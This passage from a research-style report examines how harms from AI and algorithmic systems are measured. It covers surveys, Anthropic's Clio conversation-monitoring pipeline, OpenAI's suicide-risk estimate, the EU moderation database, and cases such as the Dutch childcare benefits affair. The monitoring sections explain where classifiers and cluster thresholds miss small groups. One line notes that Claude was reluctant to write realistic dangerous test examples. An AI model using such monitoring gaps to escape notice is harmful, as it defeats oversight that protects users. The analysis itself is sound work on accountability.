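| CDT | About 1,000 US high-school students | They or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with AI | 19% | Use by anyone they know |
| Ada Lovelace and Turing | 3,513 UK residents | Had met AI-related harms at least a few times | 67% | Contact with harm |
| Consumer Reports | 2,022 US adults | Would be uncomfortable if a bank used AI to decide on their loan | About two-thirds | Worry |

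The 67% is the only figure in the table that comes from a question about harm itself, but the harms included false information and deepfakes, which people can encounter without being hurt. The figure could include someone who recognised a fake video of a politician and scrolled past it. The discomfort that teenagers reported to Common Sense Media is also ambiguous, since it could come from a clumsy compliment or from encouragement to self-harm.

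Asking about "someone you know" can make a rare experience look common. If 1% of students have had a romantic relationship with AI and each student knows about the private lives of 20 others, 19% will truthfully say that they or someone they know has had one (1 − 0.99^21). The CDT figure is therefore compatible with a true rate of 1%, or with a much higher rate if students rarely tell each other about these relationships.

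Asking users whether they were satisfied is a poor substitute for asking about harm, because people can find harmful advice helpful. In McBain and colleagues' study, about 93% of the young people who had asked AI for advice found it helpful, but a girl with an eating disorder might also say that a chatbot's tips on skipping meals had helped her. Companies can look for distress in conversations, but researchers can survey people weeks later to find out what happened afterwards.

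None of these questions would show whether an automated system had wrongly refused someone. Consumer Reports asked how people would feel about such a decision, and someone can be very worried about AI in banking without having applied for a loan. Surveys can also miss harms from new products. Thorn (2026), a US nonprofit that works against child sexual exploitation, acknowledges that its surveys of young people cannot cover every online environment.

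### Ten people in a thousand

National surveys often interview about 1,000 people, so a group that makes up 1% of the population will supply about ten of them. If an AI system has harmed 10% of this group, researchers will find one victim on average, and have a 35% chance of finding none (0.9^10). If three of the ten report harm, the group's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

A survey of 1,000 people can estimate a national average precisely, but it would include only about 10 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, too few to reveal much about the group's experience. To estimate a rate of about 10% within the group to within three percentage points, researchers need roughly 380 of its members. If they sampled the whole population at random, they would have to survey about 38,000 people to reach that many.

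Even a company with hundreds of thousands of survey responses can have too few from a particular group. Instagram wanted to know how users' bad experiences varied with their success as creators, but its sample included only nine "established" creators and 51 "emerging" ones. The researchers merged them with 698 "aspiring" creators, so the combined results mostly describe the aspiring ones.

The usual remedy is oversampling, which means interviewing more people from a small group and giving each of their answers less weight in the overall average. Suppose researchers interview 400 people from the 1% group and 600 others, and find that 20% of the group and 5% of the others have suffered a harm. The raw average is 11%, because the group is 40% of the sample. Weighting each rate by its share of the population gives 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 5%, or about 5.2%. The researchers get a sound national figure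 and a useful one for the group, although the national figure is less precise than one from an ordinary sample of 1,000 people.

Thorn (2023) designed a survey around LGBTQ+ youth because earlier surveys had often provided too little information about them. Thorn asked nearly 1,700 people aged 13–20 about their experiences online. In its general surveys from 2021 to 2023, it also set higher quotas for children of colour, but it still advises treating some results for smaller groups as "starting points".

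Oversampling a group requires a way to find its members. A benefits agency can select claimants by the nationality on their files, but nobody has a list of people who hide a disability from employers.

### When false answers outnumber true ones

A larger sample doesn't help with mistaken answers. Suppose a harm has affected 0.1% of people, and 1% of everyone else says yes in error because they misread the question, misremember the date or tick boxes carelessly. The survey will report

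0.1% + 1% × 99.9% = about 1.1%

which is 11 times the true rate. In a sample of 10,000, about ten people will be describing a real harm and about 100 will not.

These errors also hide differences between groups. If the harm affects 0.5% of one group and 0.1% of everyone else, the measured rates will be about 1.5% and 1.1%, so a fivefold difference will look like a ratio of less than 1.4. If the group's members also misread the question less often, the difference could disappear.

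Mistaken answers distort survey estimates much less when a harm is common. If 13% of teenagers received unwanted advances and 1% of the rest mistakenly said they had, the survey would report 13.9%. Surveys are therefore much more trustworthy for widespread harms than for the rare, severe ones that adverse-event systems are good at detecting.

Research on defensive gun use shows how far wrong a survey might go. Kleck and Gertz surveyed about 5,000 US adults for *Armed Resistance to Crime* (1995), and about 1.3% said they had used a gun in self-defence in the past year. That implied some 2.5 million uses a year. David Hemenway replied in *Survey Research and Self-Defense Gun Use* (1997) that a small share of false answers could account for most of that total. The national crime survey implied a figure closer to 100,000. Its interviewers ask about self-defence only after someone has described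 a crime, so a person who has not been a victim has no chance to give a false yes. Kleck and his supporters objected that this method misses people who don't want to tell a government interviewer about their gun.

Researchers on AI harm could use the same kind of filter. They could first ask who had sought medical advice from a chatbot, then what it had recommended and what they did next, rather than asking everyone whether a chatbot had ever given them dangerous medical advice. A reviewer could discard answers that did not describe such advice. The filter would also exclude some real victims, such as those too embarrassed to admit they had asked.

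### Harms that people cannot trace to AI

Survey respondents can report what happened to them more reliably than what caused it. A girl could report in Instagram's survey that a stranger had sent her sexual messages, but she would have no way of knowing how he had found her account. A survey of teenagers also could not have revealed that they made up 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults it had linked to inappropriate contact with children. That figure comes from a 2019 internal document in the First Judicial District Court's findings.

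Surveys can help detect harm from an AI system even if respondents have never heard of it, because researchers can ask about the outcome and learn about the system from another source. Suppose some of a benefits agency's offices use an algorithm to suspend payments and others do not. Researchers ask 2,000 randomly chosen claimants at each type of office whether their payments stopped in the past year and whether the agency later admitted a mistake. If 6% say yes to both at offices that use the algorithm and 3% do at the others, the algorithm may be doubling the rate of wrongful suspensions. The comparison is convincing only if the offices are otherwise similar, and it works best if the agency introduced the algorithm at randomly chosen offices first.

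Surveys unrelated to technology can also provide data on outcomes. The New Mexico court cited the state's regular survey of school pupils, which showed that persistent sadness or hopelessness among pupils in grades 9–12 was 16% higher in 2023 than in 2013. The survey could not show how much of the rise was due to Instagram, and the court acknowledged that poverty, family life and many other things also affect young people's mental health. It relied on expert witnesses, official health warnings and Meta's internal documents to conclude that problematic social media use was one of the causes.

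### People whom surveys don't reach

Most commercial surveys draw on panels of adults who have signed up to answer questions online. These panels exclude people without internet access, and usually children, prisoners and anyone who doesn't read the survey's language well. Migrants without secure status may avoid joining anything that records their address. Weighting can make the sample match the population's mix of ages and incomes, but this works only if the people who joined resemble those who did not. For example, 80-year-olds on an online panel cannot represent one who has never been online and whose bank has just replaced its telephone staff with a chatbot.

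Children and prisoners require different survey methods. Researchers usually need a parent's permission to interview a child, which may exclude children whose parents are part of the problem, and a child may give different answers if a parent is in the room. Surveys in schools avoid some of these problems but miss children who are not at school. The national crime survey covers households, so it leaves out prisoners, but the Bureau of Justice Statistics has surveyed them separately about sexual abuse. Prisoners listen to the questions through headphones and answer on a touchscreen, so they don't need to read well or speak where a guard can hear them.

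Interviewers from the community itself can reach people who would refuse to talk to an official. They speak the language, and they may know that a claimant will say "the letter from the office" rather than "the decision". But a woman might tell a stranger about a debt or a sexual message that she would hide from someone who knows her cousin. Interviewers from an advice charity may also recruit too many people with complaints, because those are the people the charity knows. Giving interviewers randomly chosen addresses and letting respondents enter the most sensitive answers themselves helps with these problems.

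When no list of a group exists, researchers can use respondent-driven sampling, which the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced in 1997. They interview a few members of the group and give each a few coupons, often three, to pass on to other members they know. They then interview anyone who brings in a coupon and give that person coupons too. Participants are paid for the interview and for each person they recruit, and they never have to give the researchers anyone's name.

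Sociable people are more likely to receive a coupon, so the researchers ask each participant how many other members of the group she knows and give her answers a weight of 1 divided by that number. The estimate is then

share harmed = sum of the harmed participants' weights ÷ sum of all participants' weights

Suppose researchers interview 100 migrants about a visa-screening system. Twenty have had an application wrongly refused, and each of them knows five other migrants. The other 80 have not, and each knows ten. Each person is weighted by one divided by the number of migrants they know, so the weights total 20 ÷ 5 = 4 for the first group and 80 ÷ 10 = 8 for the second. The estimated share of migrants wrongly refused is 4 ÷ 12, or 33%, compared with 20% from a simple count.

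The correction relies on the strong assumptions that acquaintance is mutual, that people accurately report how many others they know, and that they pass their coupons to acquaintances at random. If participants hear that the study is about visa refusals and give the coupons to friends who have had one, the estimate will be too high. The referral chains also have to be able to reach the whole group and run long enough that the choice of the first participants stops mattering. Even when these assumptions hold, the margin of error is usually much wider than for a random sample of the same size, because friends tend to have similar experiences.

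Respondent-driven sampling suits groups whose members know one another, such as migrants from the same town. It cannot reach a migrant who knows nobody else in the country. It also fails for the groups that Milano and Prunkl describe, which exist only in a news feed's calculations, because their members could not pass recruitment coupons to one another.

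## What AI companies and platforms monitor and publish

When a news feed groups people together, they may have no way to find one another, but the company that runs the feed could list them all. AI companies and online platforms keep records of what their users wrote and saw, and can search them for harm without waiting for a complaint or persuading anyone to answer a survey. But they mostly find the kinds of harm they search for, and outsiders depend on what the companies publish.

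### Automated checks on conversations

Users send chatbots millions of messages a day, more than any staff could read. Companies therefore rely on classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a conversation is to belong to a category such as threats or self-harm. The company sets a threshold, and the classifier flags any conversation whose estimate is above it. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also flags more harmless conversations.

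*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, looked for mistakes in its classifiers. Anthropic had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, on a scale from 1 to 5, and then looked for topics on which the ratings and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons and requests for help with CVs. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

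This method compares one automated judgement with another. Claude's ratings agreed well with those of human reviewers on a set of 200 conversations (a correlation of 0.84). But if Claude and the classifiers made the same errors in a particular language, the comparison would not detect them.

The ratings also measure how dangerous a conversation looks rather than how much harm it does. If a tenant politely asks about eviction and gets a polite but wrong answer, the chat would presumably score 1, the benign rating, even if she loses her home as a result.

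### How Clio finds patterns

A classifier can only look for categories that somebody has already defined. Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to find patterns that nobody has thought of. It works in five steps:

1. A small, cheap model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. It answers in English, in at most two sentences, and leaves out names, places and other identifying details.
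2. Another program converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that similar answers have similar numbers, and sorts the answers into clusters.
3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads 50 randomly chosen answers from each remaining cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a title and a short description.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that could identify someone.

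Clio then groups the clusters into broader categories, which analysts can explore on a map. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions.

Like the pooled hospital records in the lung-cancer example, Clio can reveal a pattern invisible in any single case. It found many accounts asking Claude for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but they were part of a coordinated scheme, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

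The patterns Clio finds depend on the questions asked in the first step. If it sorts conversations by what users asked for, tenants who received a wrong answer about eviction will be in the same cluster as tenants who received a correct one. An analyst could add a question about whether Claude's answers were right, but a model reviewing its own wrong answer may well make the same mistake again.

### Groups too small to appear

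Clio's minimum cluster size protects people whose conversations are unusual because, as Anthropic explains, rare topics might be specific to individuals. Clio also deliberately hides small groups, since Tamkin and colleagues treat information as private if it could identify a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees.

Anthropic does not publish the minimum number of conversations or accounts a cluster needs. Suppose the minimum is 100 conversations, each from a different account, and an analyst uses a sample of 250,000 conversations to measure how often a chatbot misunderstands people in different languages.

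| Language | Share of all conversations | Conversations in sample | Share misunderstood | Misunderstood conversations | Does the cluster appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 25,000 | 2% | 500 | Yes |
| B | 1% | 2,500 | 2% | 50 | No |
| C | 0.1% | 250 | 30% | 75 | No |

The chatbot misunderstands speakers of language C 15 times as often as speakers of language A, but only language A's problem appears as a cluster. An oversight body that took a missing cluster as a sign that there was no problem would wrongly fix language A's problem first.

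If the minimum stayed the same, a larger sample of 500,000 conversations would be enough for all three clusters to appear. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio could process 100,000 conversations for about $49, so the extra 250,000 would cost about $120 at that rate. But if a language accounts for only one conversation in a million, the analyst would need a sample of over 300 million conversations to see the same problem.

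Small groups can also go unnoticed in large clusters, because the sorting method assigns every conversation to a cluster, however poorly it fits. If a group's conversations make up 2% of a cluster, the 50 answers the model reads will include one from the group on average, with a 36% chance of including none (0.98^50). Anthropic also tells the model to write a title that reflects most of the answers instead of one or two, so the title would probably not mention the group even if one of its conversations were in the sample.

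Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes when it uses Clio for safety work. A few authorised staff can then see small clusters and trace them to individual accounts. Most published examples concern users who broke the rules, such as by reselling access to Claude or generating spam. Staff could use the same access to find out that Claude misunderstands speakers of a small language, but only if they looked for such problems.

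Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove a pattern is absent and is not useful for finding rare behaviour, even when it is serious.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". If the share was the same in February 2026, when the company reported more than 900 million weekly users, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

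OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the method only in outline. The company wrote detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and used a system that flags conversations in real traffic.

OpenAI says the 0.15% figure comes from an "initial analysis" and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It compares finding people in danger to testing for a rare disease, where false alarms can outnumber real cases. A system that misses few people in danger will therefore also flag many who are not. Surveys about rare harms have the same problem, since mistaken reports of harm can outnumber real ones.

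To correct for these errors, an analyst would need to know the system's precision (the share of flagged conversations that are real cases) and its recall (the share of real cases it flags). OpenAI explains both terms but doesn't give either number, so outsiders can't tell whether 0.15% is too high or too low.

The 0.15% figure counts people who showed signs of distress, many of whom may have received good advice, rather than people whom ChatGPT harmed. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it did not say how common they had been, so readers cannot work out how many remained. The figure also covers only one week, so the yearly total could range from 0.15% of users, if the same people appeared every week, to close to 8%, if different people appeared each week.

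OpenAI did not break the 0.15% down by age or language. Suppose 5% of users are teenagers, and 0.6% of them show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If the rate among everyone else were about 0.13%, the overall figure would still be 0.15%, even though the rate among teenagers would be more than four times the rate among other users.

In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but gave no new estimate and no breakdown. In May, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reported how usage had grown by age, gender and geography. The company had inferred users' ages and genders, partly from whether their first names are typically feminine. It could presumably calculate rates of distress for the same groups, although wrong guesses about age would distort the comparison,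 just as wrong guesses about race distort measurements of discrimination.

### Detection in other languages and dialects

A breakdown by language would be hard to interpret unless OpenAI also published its system's accuracy in each language. In the invented example below, 100,000 people use a chatbot in each of three languages, and 150 users of each language are planning suicide.

| | Language A | Language B | Language C |
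|---|---|---|---|
| People in danger | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Share of them that the system flags | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| People in danger whom it flags | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Other people whom it flags by mistake | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Share of all users flagged | 0.17% | 0.11% | 0.26% |

The true rate is 0.15% in all three languages. Language B appears to have the lowest rate because the system misses most of its speakers who are in danger. The system misses just as many speakers in danger in language C, but it raises so many false alarms there that language C appears to have the highest rate.

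Anthropic has published some figures on how Clio performs in different languages. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write almost 20,000 conversations in 15 languages, then measured how often Clio assigned them to the right topic. Accuracy ranged from 95.4% in English to 92.7% in Georgian. The difference is only 2.7 percentage points, but Clio made about 1.6 times as many errors in Georgian as in English.

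That is encouraging for the languages in the test, but all of them have millions of speakers. Claude also wrote the conversations itself, and it probably makes fewer spelling mistakes and uses less local slang than a frightened teenager. The test covered everyday topics such as financial planning. On a separate set about dangerous or unethical topics, overall accuracy fell from 94% to 84%, partly because Claude was reluctant to write realistic examples. Tamkin and colleagues did not break that result down by language, even though those topics are closer to what a safety team needs to recognise.

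Differences between dialects are even harder to see. When Clio records a conversation's language, Anthropic instructs the model to answer "Arabic", for example, rather than "Tripolitanian Arabic", a dialect from parts of Libya. Merging dialects makes the clusters larger and protects people's privacy, but nobody can use those labels to check whether Clio interprets Libyans' conversations as accurately as Egyptians'. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may misinterpret slang and sarcasm.

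When people talk to a chatbot aloud, transcription errors can also affect monitoring. Speech recognition can be less accurate for some groups, as it was for Black speakers in the test of five companies' systems. If the software mishears the only sentence in which someone mentions suicide, the transcript will contain nothing for the classifier to flag.

Companies could measure these gaps by asking fluent speakers, including speakers of the main dialects, to review random samples of unflagged conversations. This is expensive because the harm is rare. At a rate of 0.15%, 10,000 randomly chosen users would include only about 15 in danger. Reviewers could find cases faster by concentrating on conversations that the classifier almost flagged, but they would miss people if the classifier did not work at all in their language.

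### People missing from the logs

Companies often know little about who uses their systems. In 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the discussions with a review of 87 papers. Participants said it matters whether a user is a child or a doctor, for example, but that they had little way to find out without collecting identifying information. They also asked how to tell whether an adverse event was affecting some groups disproportionately, a question that still has no established answer.

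Developers can see even less when another company builds a product on their model. They learn how people use that product only if the other company monitors it and shares what it finds. Employers have a similar problem when staff use personal chatbot accounts at work.

Even a complete log of users would leave out the people those users judge with AI. Suppose a caseworker at a benefits agency pastes letters from 200 claimants into a chatbot and asks for summaries, which leave out evidence of disability. The log contains only the caseworker, who got what she asked for and has no reason to complain. The claimants have no accounts, so a system that looks for distressed users will not find them.

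Clio would not show this harm either. It counts accounts, so the 200 letters would count as coming from one person, and the cluster would fall below the minimum. If the agency used a business version of Claude, the conversations would not be in Anthropic's published studies, which exclude business customers.

A chatbot company also does not see what the caseworker does after closing the chat window. Tamkin and colleagues note that Clio covers only conversations, not the actions people take afterwards. Only the agency holds both the summaries and the decisions, so it would have to check whether claimants with disabilities lost benefits more often after its staff began using the chatbot.

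Participants in the NIST workshops warned of the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to get. A company with billions of conversations might overestimate how much it knows about harm, because what it knows is mostly about harm to its users.

### What the EU's moderation database contains

Social media platforms in the EU must publish far more about their individual decisions than chatbot companies usually do. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must generally give the user a "statement of reasons" and send a version without personal information to a public database. Each statement records what the platform did, whether it considered the content illegal or against its own rules, and whether software detected the content or made the decision.

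For *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million statements that eight platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, submitted to the database for the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day.

These statements cover only content or accounts that a platform acted on. Suppose people publish 10,000 abusive posts in each of two languages, and the platform removes 8,000 in the first language but only 2,000 in the second. The database will contain four times as many statements for the first language, so that language will appear to have more abuse, even though four times as many abusive posts remain online in the second. Likewise, the sexual messages that teenagers described in Instagram's internal survey produce no statement if moderators never act on them.

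The database is more promising for detecting the opposite harm, in which software removes posts that break no rules. A sudden rise in fully automated removals might make a researcher suspect a faulty classifier. But she can't confirm it from the database, because the statements don't link to the posts or to the people who wrote them. She also can't tell whether the platform removes more harmless posts from migrants than from other users.

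Many statements leave out useful details. Earlier studies that Trujillo and colleagues review found that platforms mostly cited their terms of service without saying which rule a post had broken, and rarely used optional fields that could explain the context. Analysts can't compare languages if platforms leave the language of the posts blank.

Platforms also publish periodic reports with overall figures. The DSA requires the largest platforms to include the accuracy of their automated moderation in each official EU language, which gives outsiders error rates that they could not calculate from the database. But each platform measures its own accuracy, and the requirement does not cover Arabic, Kurdish or Romani, which are spoken in Europe but are not official EU languages.

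### When the records disagree

The database and the reports describe the same moderation, so researchers can check one against the other. Earlier studies found that X, Facebook and Instagram disclosed a great deal of fully automated moderation in their reports but did not label the corresponding actions as fully automated in the database. If a classifier wrongly removed posts, a researcher could not tell from these records whether a person had reviewed its decisions.

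The European Commission tried to fix such problems by introducing common templates and definitions from July 2025. Trujillo and colleagues examined the first reports that followed them and found that all eight platforms still had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. Some platforms submitted conflicting information to the two systems. Facebook and Instagram sent no statements for two days in late July but caught up on 1 August.

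Reported user numbers are also unreliable, which matters to anyone using them to calculate rates. YouTube reported 47 million average monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Even after Trujillo and colleagues generously allowed for 8.5 million businesses and 2 million foreign tourists a month, YouTube's figure was 1.65 times the combined total.

Google, which owns YouTube, said in its report that the number of users should not generally exceed the number of residents and businesses combined. It suggested that it might count people more than once because privacy protections limit its ability to track them across devices. But the figures are for signed-in users, who should be easier to recognise. Dividing the number of harmed Dutch users by the reported 47 million would give a rate little more than half as high as dividing by Google's upper limit of about 26.5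 million.

The database is still useful despite these faults. Trujillo and colleagues could find them only because the records are public and the new reports are machine-readable. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the 0.15% figure in the same way.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has four months from notification, until January 2027, to comply with the category's additional duties. It will have to assess and reduce the risk of spreading illegal content and the risks its service and algorithms create for minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security.

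*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that OpenAI will also have to commission independent audits and give researchers access to data. The duty to assess mental well-being looks especially relevant to the 0.15% figure. An auditor could ask how OpenAI measured it and whether the system works as well in Maltese as in English.

It is unclear, however, whether this duty covers most of the conversations in which people discuss suicide. The EU designated ChatGPT because of its search function, which had 159.1 million users there, but someone can tell ChatGPT that she wants to die without triggering a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that the EU designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages.

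They see an argument for including ordinary chats, because OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", and the chat function could count as one. Even if it does not, they think the assessment would have to cover how the underlying model selects and presents information. The Commission has not yet settled the question in practice, and the first risk assessments should show how OpenAI interprets the requirement.

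### Access for outside researchers

Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers vetted by regulators request internal data to study systemic risks or test whether a company's countermeasures are adequate. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data already publicly accessible on the service. Public data will probably reveal little about ChatGPT, since most conversations are private.

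Vetted access could answer some questions OpenAI's post left open. A vetted researcher could ask how many conversations the system flags in each language, how many flags reviewers confirm, and how the rates differ by age. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. But Trujillo and colleagues report that researchers have faced substantial barriers in using Article 40. Researchers also have to know what to ask for, and if no one suspects that a chatbot is failing Romani speakers, nobody may request the figures.

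Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a voluntary version that the company tried in spring 2026. Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, write their own questions for Clio. Each team received the results from about 250,000 conversations but could not read the conversations. The teams were free to publish their findings even if they embarrassed the company.

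The Stanford team found that over half of the conversations involved tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo, which suggests mistakes could do real damage. The Oxford team studied how people feel while using Claude, and METR studied how much time it saves programmers. None of these projects set out to compare harm between groups.

The arrangement gave researchers more freedom than a company's own reports do, but Anthropic still chose the partners, paid for the runs and reviewed every cluster description before sharing it. It removed or edited less than 5% of the clusters in each study, mainly to avoid publicising ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers why.

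Checking the results was difficult because nobody could read the conversations behind them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when nothing went wrong, which makes harm look more common than it is. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading clusters. It advises researchers to let Claude answer that nothing notable happened.

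### The companies' case for withholding data

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and removing their names may not protect them. If a company reported that a few speakers of a rare language had asked how to leave a violent husband, their neighbours might guess who they were. Anthropic counts it as a harm if someone learns something sensitive about the members of a recognisable local congregation, even without learning who said what.

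*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that private details could leak from summaries like Clio's in tests on a local copy of the system. For the outside studies, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the published clusters. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a particular piece of popular software. Anthropic then planned to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster, which should make people harder to identify but will also hide more small groups.

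Security is another reason for secrecy. Tamkin and colleagues do not reveal how many clusters Clio creates, because people who run networks of fake accounts could use the number to work out how much activity would escape notice. Under Article 40, a company can ask regulators to change a researcher's request if releasing the data would seriously weaken its security or expose trade secrets.

Companies also have self-interested reasons to withhold information. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from releasing data about their users, although Anthropic published some of its own. Participants in the NIST workshops said that some organisations have an incentive to hide information that would be useful to society but unfavourable to them.

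The privacy argument seems strong for descriptions of what a few dozen people discussed, but much weaker for simple rates. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users spoke a particular language, that would be 90,000 people. At a rate of 0.15%, the system would flag about 135 of them in a week, enough to estimate the share flagged to within about 17% of its value. Publishing that share would reveal nothing about any one speaker. For smaller languages, OpenAI could combine several weeks of data or give the figures to a regulator in confidence.

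Privacy also does not prevent a company from examining small groups itself. Anthropic's safety staff already work without minimum cluster sizes when they look for people who misuse Claude. They could use the same access to look for groups that Claude serves badly, and hire speakers of those groups' languages to check what the software missed.

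## Harms found by affected people, researchers and journalists

Companies and agencies can search their own records for groups they serve badly, but in several of the best-documented cases of hidden harm, outsiders did the searching. The people harmed were Dutch parents, US hospital patients, and people whom US police mistook for someone else. They all had some official channel open to them, but none of those channels revealed the pattern of harm.

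### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In 2014, the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, stopped payments to 232 families who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. It suspected the agency of fraud but had not established that the parents had done anything wrong. Many other parents across the country lost benefits in similar investigations, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

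The parents could object to the authority, appeal to a court or complain to the National Ombudsman. These channels recorded the affair as separate disputes over missing receipts and signatures. Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, let the authority reclaim a whole year's benefit from parents who could not prove they had paid their small share of the costs.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the Eindhoven agency, represented many of the parents and could see that the authority had treated them all alike. In 2017, the Ombudsman criticised the handling of the 232 cases. Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws then pursued the story, as did members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice". The government resigned a month later, more than six years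 after the payments stopped.

González Pérez's clients came under suspicion because of their childminding agency, but the tax authority also used a risk-scoring model to choose which benefit applications officials would examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) dates the model to 2013. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Parents could not have discovered this by comparing letters, because the letters did not mention a score. The Dutch data protection authority can demand a government agency's internal files. In July 2020, about seven years after the model came into use, it reported that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

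Officials knew about some of the harm in the affair and disregarded it. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser in the benefits office, wrote in a memo that the office had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Palmen is now the minister in charge of compensation, and in September 2026 she had to intervene again to prevent further delays, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

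The number of officially recognised victims now overstates the harm. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that the newspaper NRC found the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. Each received €30,000 or more. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about this, and that people who had suffered real injustice waited longer for help. Anyone using the compensation files to compare groups would therefore have to allow for false claims as well as missing ones.

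Some of the hardest-to-reach victims may still miss out. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the government had promised to review the files of all the children taken into care but is not doing so for now. Under a proposed law, victims in the Dutch Caribbean would have until September 2027 to apply for additional help (Curaçao Chronicle's *Curaçao Victims of Dutch Childcare Benefits Scandal Face 2027 Deadline*), so those who learned only after that date that they had been victims would generally be too late.

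### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

The US algorithm that rated Black patients as lower risk than equally ill white patients helped hospitals choose people for a programme of extra care. The hospital where researchers studied it automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider others in the top 45%, so doctors could correct some of the algorithm's mistakes. Patients who were wrongly left out could not challenge those mistakes, because they received neither an invitation nor a refusal.

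*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared Black and white patients who had the same algorithm score. The researchers had access to the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. If the hospital had selected patients by illness instead, the share of selected patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

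The error became visible only when the researchers compared the algorithm's scores with how ill patients were, which the developer had not designed it to predict. Inspecting the algorithm's inputs would not have revealed the error, because race was not one of them. Testing its cost predictions, which it was designed to make, would also have missed the error, because they were about equally accurate for Black and white patients.

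The findings came out in October 2019, about four years after the last patient records. The developer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the developer changed the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

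In 2024, the US health department issued a rule against discrimination through tools of this kind. The rule required health-care organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race as inputs. A hospital that checked only whether race was an input would still have missed this algorithm.

### Pulse oximeters and blood tests

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a fingertip. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, and readings for people with dark skin are more often too high, so a patient's reading can look normal when she is short of oxygen. The ordinary device does not use AI, but its errors are similar to those of an AI program that is less accurate for one group.

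The FDA's adverse-event reports could hardly reveal this. A reading of 94% looks normal even when the true figure is 87%, so a nurse would have no reason to report the device.

A 1990 study of patients on ventilators had already found larger pulse oximeter errors in Black patients, and later laboratory studies found similar errors in volunteers with dark skin. The FDA's 2013 guidance recommended testing oximeters on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin. But doctors had no estimate of how often the error hid a dangerous oxygen level in ordinary hospital care.

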